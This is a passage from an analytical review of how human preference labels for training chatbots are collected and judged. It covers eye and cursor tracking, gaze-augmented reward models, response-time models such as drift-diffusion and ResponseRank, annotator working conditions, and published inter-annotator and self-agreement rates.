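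The researchers also used DPO to train eight small language models on the predicted choices. An AI judge scored the answers out of ten before and after this training:

| Source of the preference labels | Average improvement |
| --- | --- |
| The workers' actual choices | 0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 0.12 |
| Random forest, cursor and gaze | 0.19 |
| Random forest, cursor without gaze | 0.35 |

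The cursor-only forest did three times as well as the workers' actual choices, which is strange because it learned from those choices and got more than a third of them wrong. Perhaps the cursor data helped it discount careless clicks. A simpler explanation is that the training methods differed. The researchers used a version of DPO that emphasises confident predictions for the forest, but ordinary DPO for the actual choices, which came without confidence scores. The forest with both cursor and gaze data was more accurate than the cursor-only one but produced a smaller improvement, so accuracy at predicting choices isn't a reliable guide to what will help in training.

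### What the recordings show about prompts

Neither dataset shows how people read the prompt. In OASST-ETC the prompt had its own screen, and the paper reports reading measures only for the responses. The prompt may have affected how participants read, but the evidence is indirect and weak. The researchers compared participants' reading with the words that three reward models weighted most heavily, and the match was closer when the models received the prompt along with the response. However, adding a prompt could change how a model weights words for many reasons.

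IFLLM tracked gaze only inside the response boxes. Its workers also wrote their own questions, so they already knew what they wanted to find out. A hired annotator has to work this out from a stranger's message and may need to reread it. IFLLM is therefore a better guide to how ordinary users judge answers to their own questions than to how annotators work. The best evidence on how annotators read prompts is still PreferRead, which recorded how people read both the prompt and the responses.

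A study of image comparisons gives indirect evidence that prompts can take up a lot of attention. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people chose between two AI-generated images for a written prompt, with everything on one screen. They took 11 seconds on average but looked at the images for only 4.4 seconds. The other 6.6 seconds include blinks and glances elsewhere, but people may well have looked at the prompt for longer than at either image.

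### Adding gaze to reward models

If gaze contains information about preferences, a reward model might predict them better when given gaze data. The best-known attempt at this is GazeReward, described in *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2025). Almost no preference dataset includes eye-tracking data, so GazeReward uses synthetic gaze. A separate model, trained on recordings of people reading ordinary texts, predicts how long a reader would look at each word of the prompt and response. A small network converts these predictions into the same format as the reward model's internal representation of the text, and GazeReward either adds the two together or places them side by side. Training uses the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

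The researchers tried several variants on three base models. This table shows the best variant for each:

| Base model | OASST1, without gaze | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, without gaze | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

The paper reports gains of more than 10%, but these are relative. The best gains are between four and nine percentage points. The test sets had only about 400 comparisons each, so sampling error alone makes each accuracy uncertain by two or three points, and picking the best of several variants slightly overstates the method's benefit. But the gains appear across both datasets and all three models, so they are probably real.

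The researchers also tested the models on RewardBench, a separate benchmark, where Mistral's accuracy rose from 41% without gaze data to about 60% with it. The gain is large partly because the model without gaze data did worse than random guessing.

We can't learn anything about the people who made the labels from these gains, because the gaze predictor gets only the same text as the reward model. It would predict the same reading times whether the annotator had read every word or none. Any benefit must come from general knowledge about how people read, or from giving the reward model extra inputs and layers to train. The main experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, because they compare GazeReward with a model that has no gaze input. Scrambling the predicted reading times would be a better control, since a gain that survived it would have little to do with reading.

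Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined the method. Readers take in some text on either side of the word they are looking at, and in English they take in more on the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each predicted reading time over the neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words). A token i receives a share of the time predicted for token j in proportion to

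exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the spread and can differ between left and right. The reward model learns both widths during training. In the most accurate setting they averaged 0.8 on the left and 3.5 on the right, so the next token to the right got 96% as much as the central one, while the next to the left got 46%.

Compared with GazeReward's original method, this raised accuracy on OASST1 from about 69% to 75% when the model placed the gaze data and text side by side, and from about 70% to 71.5% when it added them together. The larger gains came in the settings where the original method was unstable, with a standard deviation of four or five points across training runs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from avoiding bad runs.

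Other researchers have used gaze at different points in training. In *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025) used predicted gaze to divide the reward for a whole response among its words. They found that RLHF with gaze either reached the same performance sooner or performed slightly better. *AlEYEgnment* (Bondar, Reich and Jäger, 2025) reports gains from both real and synthetic gaze, but the task was to judge whether sentences were grammatical, which is very different from choosing between chatbot answers.

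### Preference, effort or page layout?

Gaze recordings mix all three, and the time people spend on a response can point in opposite directions. IFLLM workers tended to spend more time on the response they chose, whereas OASST-ETC participants spent more time per word on responses that other people had ranked lower. These findings can both be true because the first concerns total time and the second concerns average time per word. But a developer who assumed that people look longer at what they like would misread the OASST-ETC data.

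The picture study gives the clearest view of preference. Participants divided their gaze evenly between the two images until about a second before they decided, then shifted towards the one they chose. By the end, they were spending about 80% of their looking time on it. The last image they looked at predicted their choice 76% of the time. Without that last look, the other gaze measures predicted it 68% of the time. Much of the signal therefore comes when the person is about to press a key anyway, and Papadopoulos and colleagues think it is premature to train reward models on gaze without asking people for their choice.

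Gaze may be more useful for showing how sure people were, which an ordinary label doesn't record. Participants switched between the images more often when their confidence was low (0.38 times a second) than when it was high (0.31). The number of switches identified high-confidence choices with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "uncertain". This fits PreferRead's finding that annotators who went back and forth between responses agreed less with others.

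Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labels that appear confident based on the gaze data. This could backfire with careless annotators, because someone who glances at one response and clicks on it hardly switches between the two, and so would appear very confident. Before weighting labels this way, a developer would need to check that the annotator had read both responses.

Recordings are better at revealing a lack of effort than at proving that someone was careful. If neither the gaze nor the cursor ever enters response B, the annotator probably hasn't read it, provided the tracking works, but an annotator whose gaze covers every line may still have been thinking about something else. Partial reading is harder to interpret because layout affects it. It is normal to read little of the end of a long response, or to move faster through the left-hand box, so a fair check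 would compare an annotator with other people reading responses of the same length in the same position.

Eye and cursor tracking also poses a privacy risk. Chang and colleagues didn't store video, and they anonymised the workers' identities, but they worry that their results will encourage companies to track users without consent. They cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate chatbot answers, which gives companies a reason to look for other ways to collect preferences. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that someone could secretly infer people's preferences from their gaze and manipulate them.

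Webcams seem hard to justify for paid annotation. Removing the gaze features from IFLLM's best predictor reduced performance by only 1.5 percentage points, so cursor data provides most of the benefit without a camera, although annotators should still know that their cursor is being recorded. Synthetic gaze avoids the privacy problem because it doesn't record the annotator, but for the same reason it can't show who read the responses.

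## What the time spent on a comparison shows

Timing annotators is much easier than tracking their eyes. The labelling page only has to record when a comparison appears and when the annotator submits an answer. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) point out in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* that time stamps yield response times even from experiments whose designers weren't interested in timing.

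People decide quickly when one option is clearly better, so psychologists who study simple choices usually interpret a fast decision as a sign that the choice was easy. This conflicts with the obvious use of these times, which is to discard quick labels as careless.

### The drift-diffusion model

The standard model of this effect is the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. In this model, an annotator keeps a running balance of the evidence for response A against response B. The balance starts at zero. As the annotator thinks, it drifts towards the better response at a rate equal to the reward gap r, while random noise pushes it up and down. The annotator chooses A when the balance reaches a boundary at +a, and B when it reaches −a. The number a is the amount of evidence the annotator wants before deciding, so a hasty annotator has a low a.

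Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for the choice and the average time:

P(annotator chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average decision time = (a / r) × tanh(ar)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as ar grows. At a gap of zero, the average time is a². If a is ½, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so drift-diffusion makes the usual assumption about choices and adds a prediction about time. The units of time are arbitrary, and this table sets them so that a toss-up takes 20 seconds on average:

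| Reward gap | Chance of choosing A | Average decision time | Standard deviation of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 20 s | 16 s |
| 1.1 | 75% | 18 s | 15 s |
| 2.2 | 90% | 15 s | 11 s |
| 4.4 | 99% | 9 s | 6 s |

Annotators decide clear cases faster on average, but decision times vary so much that a label given in nine seconds could easily come from a comparison between two equally good answers. Even if people behaved exactly as the model predicts, a developer would need many decision times to estimate the gap in quality between one pair of answers.

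The model also implies that, for a given comparison and boundary, the time an annotator takes is independent of which response they choose. At a gap of 2.2, the 10% of annotators who choose the worse response take as long on average as the 90% who choose the better one. A quick label is therefore no more likely to be wrong than a slow one on the same comparison, unless the quick annotator had a lower boundary.

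Here are two situations that produce the same split:

| | Close call, careful annotators | Clearer case, hasty annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward gap | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Boundary | ½ | ¼ |
| Chance of choosing A | 75% | 75% |
| Average decision time | 18 s | 4.5 s |

A reward model fitted to the choices would estimate a gap of 1.1 in both cases, because the choices depend only on the gap multiplied by the boundary. The times differ by a factor of four, so timing could in principle distinguish two of the explanations for a 75% split in the ibuprofen example, a close call and careless annotators.

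The time spent on a comparison can help identify hasty labels only when the comparison has several labels. Careful annotators would also average 4.5 seconds if the gap between the two responses were about 8.8, but then practically all of them would choose A. With a single quick label, a developer can't tell whether the answer was obvious or the annotator rushed.

### Adding time to preference learning

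Sawarni and colleagues use the model to improve reward models. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the two formulas combine into

r = a × (average choice) / (average decision time)

Decision time helps most with obvious comparisons. When nearly everyone chooses A, a gap of 4.4 is hard to distinguish from one of 8.8 using choices alone, but the larger gap would halve the decision time. For simple linear reward models, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, and far more slowly when decision times are added.

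In practice, a dataset may have only one time for each comparison, so the average has to come from a prediction. The method first fits a rough reward model r̃ to the choices and predicts an expected time t for each comparison. It then fits the final model r by minimising the average of

[Y − (T − t) r̃ − r t]²

where Y is the choice, T is the actual time, and a is set to 1. The middle term corrects for the difference between the actual and expected times, which means small errors in r̃ and t have very little effect on the final model.

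The method assumes that all annotators share one reward function and one boundary. The boundary can be unknown as long as it is the same throughout, because a different boundary only changes the scale of the rewards. The method also needs a reasonable estimate of how long people take to see and read the options before they start weighing them.

In one test with 2,000 simulated comparisons and a boundary of ½, adding response times reduced the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3. All the response times in the paper are simulated, including those for a dataset of real AI-generated images, so the experiments test the method on the assumption that people follow the model and don't test the assumption itself.

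Uneven effort breaks the assumption of a shared boundary. Consider again the hasty annotators, whose true gap was 2.2. Ignoring their times gives an estimate of 1.1, which is half the true gap. Using their times while assuming the normal boundary of ½ gives 4.4, which is twice the true gap. In other words, the ordinary method mistakes haste for indifference, and the timed method mistakes it for a strong preference. (Instant random clicks are an odd exception. They reduce the average choice and the average time in the same proportion, so they cancel out.)

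In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that all annotators have the same preferences. Suppose three quarters of annotators slightly prefer the shorter of two accurate answers, while a quarter strongly prefer the warmer one. Choices alone favour the shorter answer. But if the minority decide much faster, their times suggest they care more, and the average preference may favour the warmer answer. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and times together are enough to recover the average preference, even if each anonymous annotator labels only one comparison.

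They tested this on 13,793 real choices between money today and more money later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the average preference, their estimate reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement is small because choices alone already did very well.

Their proof still requires everyone to have the same boundary, though they acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators or over time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to infer a new group's preferences from a few examples, again with a single reward function for each group.

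### Reading takes most of the time

Researchers have mostly tested drift-diffusion on choices that people can take in at a glance, such as which snack to eat. Comparing chatbot answers involves much more reading. An average PreferRead comparison had about 350 words, which would take around 90 seconds to read at an ordinary 230 words a minute. An annotator who reads 10% more slowly needs an extra nine seconds, almost as much as the difference between a toss-up and a 99% case in the first table.

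Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time before a decision starts as constant when the task involves pictures, but that it may depend on the text when the task involves language. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) lists other influences on response time, including tiredness, boredom, experience and pay. People can also be slow because they feel strongly about two options for conflicting reasons. The recorded time also includes any interruptions while the timer is running.

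Evidence in a text doesn't arrive at a steady rate, although the drift-diffusion model assumes it does. In the model, a hasty annotator's choices get closer to 50–50 but still favour the better response. When the decisive error comes near the end of a response, however, a hasty annotator may stop before reaching it and choose the response that contains it.

### ResponseRank: comparing each annotator's times

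ResponseRank is designed to avoid most of these problems by using only the ranking of the times from shortest to longest, and only within groups of similar comparisons. The simplest grouping is by annotator, so that a slow reader doesn't appear to be unsure about everything.

Suppose an annotator takes 40 seconds over one comparison and 70 seconds over another of similar length. ResponseRank treats the first as the stronger preference. If s₁ and s₂ are the reward model's gaps in favour of the two chosen responses, training maximises

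[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

This is the probability of ranking the first comparison above the second, and both above an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which accounts for the 1s in the formula. Gaps of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.49, while gaps of 1 and 2 give 0.22. Training therefore favours the chosen response in both comparisons, but more strongly in the quicker one. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

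Kaufmann and colleagues first tried this on simulated choices and times, with five groups that worked at different speeds. Each run used 50 training comparisons, and these are average accuracies over 100 runs:

| Simulated data | Choices only | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups | ResponseRank with shuffled times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
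| Noisy choices and times | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

The gain was smallest on the drift-diffusion data, where individual times are noisiest. Comparing times across groups that worked at different speeds was worse than ignoring time altogether. (The paper's text says that the version without groups stayed slightly above the baseline, but its own tables show it below choices alone on all three datasets.)

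### Times from real annotators

At least one public preference dataset, MultiPref, records how long annotators took, though Echenique and colleagues write that standard preference datasets don't yet log response times. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses and 227 annotators. Four people judged each comparison, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on one randomly chosen label per comparison. They grouped the times by annotator and by text length, and also tried other measures of how strong a preference was. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench benchmark, and averaged 30 runs:

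| Measure of preference strength | RewardBench 2 score |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Time spent | 47.2% |
| Annotator's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking comparisons by time spent did no better than ranking them at random, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, time and random order again scored almost the same, at 72.4% and 72.2%.

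The paper's appendix gives the underlying correlations, using agreement among the four annotators as a stand-in for the true strength of preference. Within a typical annotator's work, the correlation between time and agreement was −0.08. Drift-diffusion predicts a negative correlation, and the result also fits PreferRead, where pairs of annotators who disagreed read slightly more slowly. But time accounts for less than 1% of the variation in agreement. Time was much more strongly correlated with text length, at +0.47. When the researchers also compared only texts of similar length, the correlation between time and agreement shrank to −0.05, so length explained part of the already weak correlation.

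These figures probably understate what a cleaner measurement would find. The recorded time also includes the time MultiPref's annotators spent rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justifying their preferences. Four votes are a crude measure of how strong a preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that time may be more informative when annotators simply choose between two responses.

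Haste may also have weakened the correlation, if some quick labels came from easy comparisons and others from careless annotators, because the two groups would have opposite effects on it. There is a faint hint of this in the results. When the researchers ranked times without any grouping, the model did worse on the held-out comparisons than it did with random order. They suggest that some consistently fast annotators may have given poor labels, which the method then treated as strong preferences. They also suggest that the method may have treated all long texts as weak preferences.

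Agreement among annotators worked better than time spent, but it costs more to collect, while time is free to record. Kaufmann and colleagues report that using agreement matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons, but each one needed four annotators instead of one. The extra votes don't explain the whole gain, since feeding them into ordinary Bradley-Terry training as probabilities made no significant difference.

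### Time limits and pay in commercial work

Commercial annotators may work under pressures that these datasets don't capture. In *digital boss*, a personal blog post about doing AI-training work, Salomons (2026) describes tasks with timers and performance measures based on the time spent. If Salomons went over the expected time, the software gave the task to someone else. The work included reviewing the output of generative models, and Salomons felt forced to rush it.

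AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, covers time pressure along with low wages, unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows Katya (a pseudonym), who trained AI through the data company Mercor. Her first project ended without warning. Mercor then offered her another, rating chatbot conversations, with a briefing 45 minutes later on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

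Pay varies widely. A 2025 report from the news agency AFP, published by Dawn, was headlined *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work*. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, lists rates advertised on 4 December 2026 of $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. These rates are for specialists and don't show what ordinary annotators receive. An hourly rate also doesn't show how many minutes someone gets for each comparison.

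The way annotators are paid may matter as much as the amount. An annotator who earns 60 cents per comparison makes $18 an hour by spending two minutes on each one, and $36 by spending one minute. Hourly pay removes this incentive to rush, but a strict time limit can bring the pressure back.

Comparisons that involve long texts or close calls take longest, so under a time limit annotators are most likely to cut those short or lose them to someone faster. The limit also makes the recorded times less useful, because it removes the slow ones that might have helped identify difficult comparisons. Annotators who know they are being timed may also change their behaviour, for instance by leaving a finished task open so that they don't appear careless.

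These accounts are good evidence that some people do this work in a hurry or when tired, but they can't show how many labels are wrong as a result. To measure that, a company would have to assign time limits at random and compare the accuracy of the labels.

### When a label is too fast

A short time is the most convincing sign of low effort when the annotator could not have read the text that quickly. An annotator who judges a 350-word comparison in ten seconds would have to read more than 2,000 words a minute. One minute for the same comparison is quick but believable, especially if one response goes wrong early and the annotator stops reading it. Any cut-off should depend on the length of the comparison, because ten seconds is enough time to judge two one-line answers.

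A label made too quickly for the annotator to have read both responses may still be correct, since a glance is enough if one response is blank or in the wrong language. A pattern across many comparisons is stronger evidence of whether someone is reading. Annotators who read the responses should generally take longer on longer ones, as MultiPref's annotators did. Someone who takes about 15 seconds regardless of length probably isn't reading them.

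Slow labels are better evidence that a comparison is hard when several annotators take longer than they usually do for texts of that length and then disagree. A single slow annotator may have taken a break, and several who are slow but agree may have been checking facts. Someone who looks up whether ibuprofen interferes with blood-pressure drugs will be slow but right, and a training method that treats slow labels as weak preferences would give that label less weight than a quick guess.

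## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Few datasets record how annotators read, but most teams that collect preference labels report how often their annotators agree, which only requires a second annotator to label some of the comparisons. Researchers can learn more about where disagreement comes from by showing the same person the same comparison twice, but very few studies have done this.

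### Published agreement rates

OpenAI's earliest figures come from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which annotators picked the best of four texts, so guessing would have given 25% agreement. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with the annotators they had hired 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% of the time on summaries. Later teams mostly asked people to choose between two texts, so guessing would give 50%. OpenAI reported agreement above 70% in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and, for InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported 63%, which the company's own researchers called poor.

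Three academic papers then reported similar figures: *Safe RLHF* (2023) for crowdworkers, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) for a small evaluation, and *RMB* (2024) for students. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated agreement from all the individual labels in two larger datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calculated agreement only after filtering the labels.

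Recent work often uses more specialised material, such as travel plans (*TripScore*, 2025), legal questions (*LegalRewardBench*, 2026) and tests of social intelligence (*SocialArena*, 2026). Lv, Zhou and colleagues hired 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers to check how well AI judges agreed with them.

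Some of these studies use versions of kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as Krippendorff's alpha does. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Source | What annotators compared | Whose labels | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Four texts: sentiment; summaries | Researchers and hired annotators | 38%; 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries | Hired annotators | 72% |
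| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Responses to instructions | Screened annotators; unscreened ones | 73%; 77% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Chatbot replies | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% |
| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | Helpfulness; safety | Crowdworkers | 69%; 67% |
| *How Far Can Camels Go?*, 2023 | Two responses, ties allowed | Two annotators per pair | 72%, with half points for ties |
| *RMB*, 2024 | Helpfulness; harmlessness | Students | 70%; 86% |
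| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | MultiPref; HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators per pair | Weighted kappa 0.27; 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | HelpSteer3 | The three closest labels per pair | Weighted kappa 0.89 |
| *TripScore*, 2025 | Travel plans, three possible labels | Three annotators | 72% |
| de Langis and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbot replies | Prolific workers | Alpha 0.25 |
| Lv and colleagues, 2026 | Long research reports | Experts | 71%; kappa 0.43 |
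| *LegalRewardBench*, 2026 | Legal answers, with a rubric | A 5% sample labelled twice | About 80% |
| *SocialArena*, 2026 | Two responses, four possible labels | Three annotators | All three agreed on 39% |
| *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 2026 | Two answers, ties allowed | Five of six annotators | Alpha 0.47 |

Most raw agreement rates for two-way choices fall between 60% and 80%, with no clear improvement over time. Annotators may still have become more careful, because the responses they compare have also changed, and good answers are harder to rank.

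### Why the rates are hard to compare

How ties are scored can alone change the agreement rate by 20 percentage points. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had pairs of annotators label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data as A, B or "None", and annotators chose "None" 20% of the time. Here are four ways of scoring the same labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev report the first and last, and the other two follow from their figures.

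| Scoring rule | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Both annotators must give the same label | 59% |
| Half a point if only one of them chose "None" | 70% |
| Leave out comparisons where either chose "None" | About 72% |
| Full point if either chose "None" | 81% |

*How Far Can Camels Go?* uses the second rule and Stiennon and colleagues used the third. Both report 72% agreement, but their annotators may agree no more often than those in a study reporting 59%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of disagreements were between an annotator who called a tie and one who picked a side. When both annotators picked a side, they agreed much better, with an average kappa of 0.68.

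Chance baselines can be misleading too. *SocialArena* compares its 39% rate of full agreement with the 6.25% expected if three people choose among four labels at random. But if annotators rarely use two of the labels, the right baseline is closer to the 25% expected with two labels. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), nearly all the answers to one question were the same, and two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, slightly less than the 97.77% expected by chance.

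Agreement also depends on which comparisons annotators are given. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the annotator and the difficulty of the comparison. Lv and colleagues had people and a language model filter out weak reports and kept only the two best for each question, because a model learns less from obvious pairs. Their 71% is therefore more impressive than the same figure would be for a random sample.

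Some teams also remove disagreement before measuring it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* leaves out the annotator who agreed least with the others. HelpSteer3 removes much more disagreement. Three to five people rate each pair of responses from −3 to 3, with no zero. Wang and colleagues keep only the three closest ratings, and drop the pair if those still differ by more than two points.

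This filtering would produce high agreement even if five people rated every pair completely at random. At least three ratings would fall on the same side of zero, and ratings on the same side are never more than two points apart, so no pair would be dropped. The surviving ratings would have a weighted kappa above 0.8, so the published 0.89 is almost no evidence that the original annotators agreed. The labels clearly aren't random, though, because reward models trained on them scored about ten points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks. HelpSteer2 had a weighted kappa of 0.39 with all its labels included, while a later set of preferences for the same project, filtered like HelpSteer3, had 0.88.

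### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate understates how often each annotator is right, because two people can disagree when only one of them makes a mistake. *TripScore* converts one figure into the other by assuming that every comparison has a correct label, that each annotator finds it with the same probability r, and that mistakes are random. With K possible labels, two annotators agree if both are right or both make the same mistake:

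agreement = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

For the travel plans, which have three possible labels (K = 3), 71.7% agreement gives r = 0.84, where r is the probability that an annotator is right. With two labels, the 62.5% agreement implied by PreferRead's alpha would mean that each annotator is right 75% of the time.

*TripScore* checks the model by predicting how often all three annotators agree, and the prediction is very close to the observed 59%. This test is easy to pass, since almost any model would predict something similar if three-way splits are rare. It's also doubtful that mistakes are independent, since annotators who skip the end of a response can miss the same error. If people want different things from a response, there may be no correct label for r to refer to.

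### What annotators disagree about

Researchers have tried to separate the causes of disagreement by changing the task and by reading the disputed pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev changed the task by having 33 students on a graduate computer science course label the same data in two ways. In one condition the students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between two responses and said how much better their choice was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

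| | Ratings turned into preferences | Direct preferences | Same annotator, ratings against preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same label | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Same label, or either chose "None" | 86% | 81% | 88% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Direct comparison was hardly more reliable than separate ratings, although people are usually said to find comparing easier. More surprisingly, annotators matched their own earlier judgements only 60% of the time (last column), about as often as they matched someone else's. But two equal ratings count as "None", which happens often with only five possible scores. Reversals are a better measure of inconsistency, and these were rarer within one person (12%) than between two people making direct comparisons (19%).

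Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same comparisons were ambiguous in both formats, counting a comparison as ambiguous if its two annotators were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous comparisons was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they conclude that ambiguity depends more on the format than on the comparison. I would need a different control to accept this conclusion.

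With only two annotators per comparison, a large gap can easily appear in one round and vanish in the next by chance, even if the comparison is equally ambiguous both times. Nobody repeated the same format, which would have shown how much overlap to expect.

Asking annotators to judge one criterion at a time can increase agreement. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was probably because people weighed the two criteria differently.

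Zhang and colleagues read the disputed pairs instead. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. This covered 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They developed ten categories of cause from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of them then categorised 50 more from each:

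| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
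| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotator error.

This goes further than their method allows. They could see how two responses differed, but not why someone chose one of them. Most pairs differ in length or format, including pairs that everyone agrees on, so finding such a difference in a disputed pair doesn't show that it caused the dispute. The table also has no category for careless reading (its "errors" are the chatbot's mistakes), and it's hard to see how anyone could have assigned pairs to one. If one annotator noticed a wrong fact near the end of a long answer and another had stopped reading, the pair could appear under errors, length, or both.

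Forcing people to choose can also produce disagreement where there is hardly any. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. Three people saw each prompt, and for 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%, so the result is weak evidence that several points of view coexist. It is safer to conclude that people often find several responses good enough, in which case a forced choice between them may mean very little.

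### What self-agreement can show

Suppose one annotator chooses A with probability p₁ each time they see a comparison, and another with probability p₂, and neither remembers their earlier answer. The first repeats their own label with probability p₁² + (1 − p₁)². The two agree with each other with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Subtracting this from the average of their self-agreement rates leaves

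(p₁ − p₂)²

So the gap between self-agreement and inter-annotator agreement measures how much annotators differ from each other in a lasting way. Here is what it would look like for the ibuprofen example, where 75% of annotators choose A:

| Reason for the 75% split | Agreement between annotators | Self-agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone leans towards A on a close call | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Half always choose A, half always guess | 62.5% | 75% |
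| Three quarters always want A, the rest always want B | 62.5% | 100% |

Inter-annotator agreement is the same in every row, but self-agreement differs. Self-agreement can't identify every kind of carelessness, though. If every annotator reads properly half of the time and guesses the other half, the result looks the same as when two responses are close in quality.

### The same comparison three days later

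The most direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past questions, one written with access to their personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Preferred the same response again |
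| --- | --- |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

These people should have been unusually consistent, because they knew what they had wanted from the question and a language model had picked pairs that differed substantially. But the scale included "about the same", and moving to it counted as a change, so some of the 24 changes may reflect doubt rather than a reversed preference.

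The difference of 15 percentage points could easily be luck, because its standard error is about 11 points, even before allowing for all the data coming from only ten people. Strong preferences would plausibly be more stable, though, and the researchers tested their models only on those.

If 68% were a typical rate of self-agreement, two annotators with identical tastes would also agree with each other only about 68% of the time. Many of the rates in the first table are close to that, which would suggest that lasting differences in taste explain little of the disagreement and would count against Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. But the two sets of rates come from different people judging different material, so the comparison is only suggestive. Nobody seems to have measured both kinds of agreement on a large set of ordinary chatbot comparisons.

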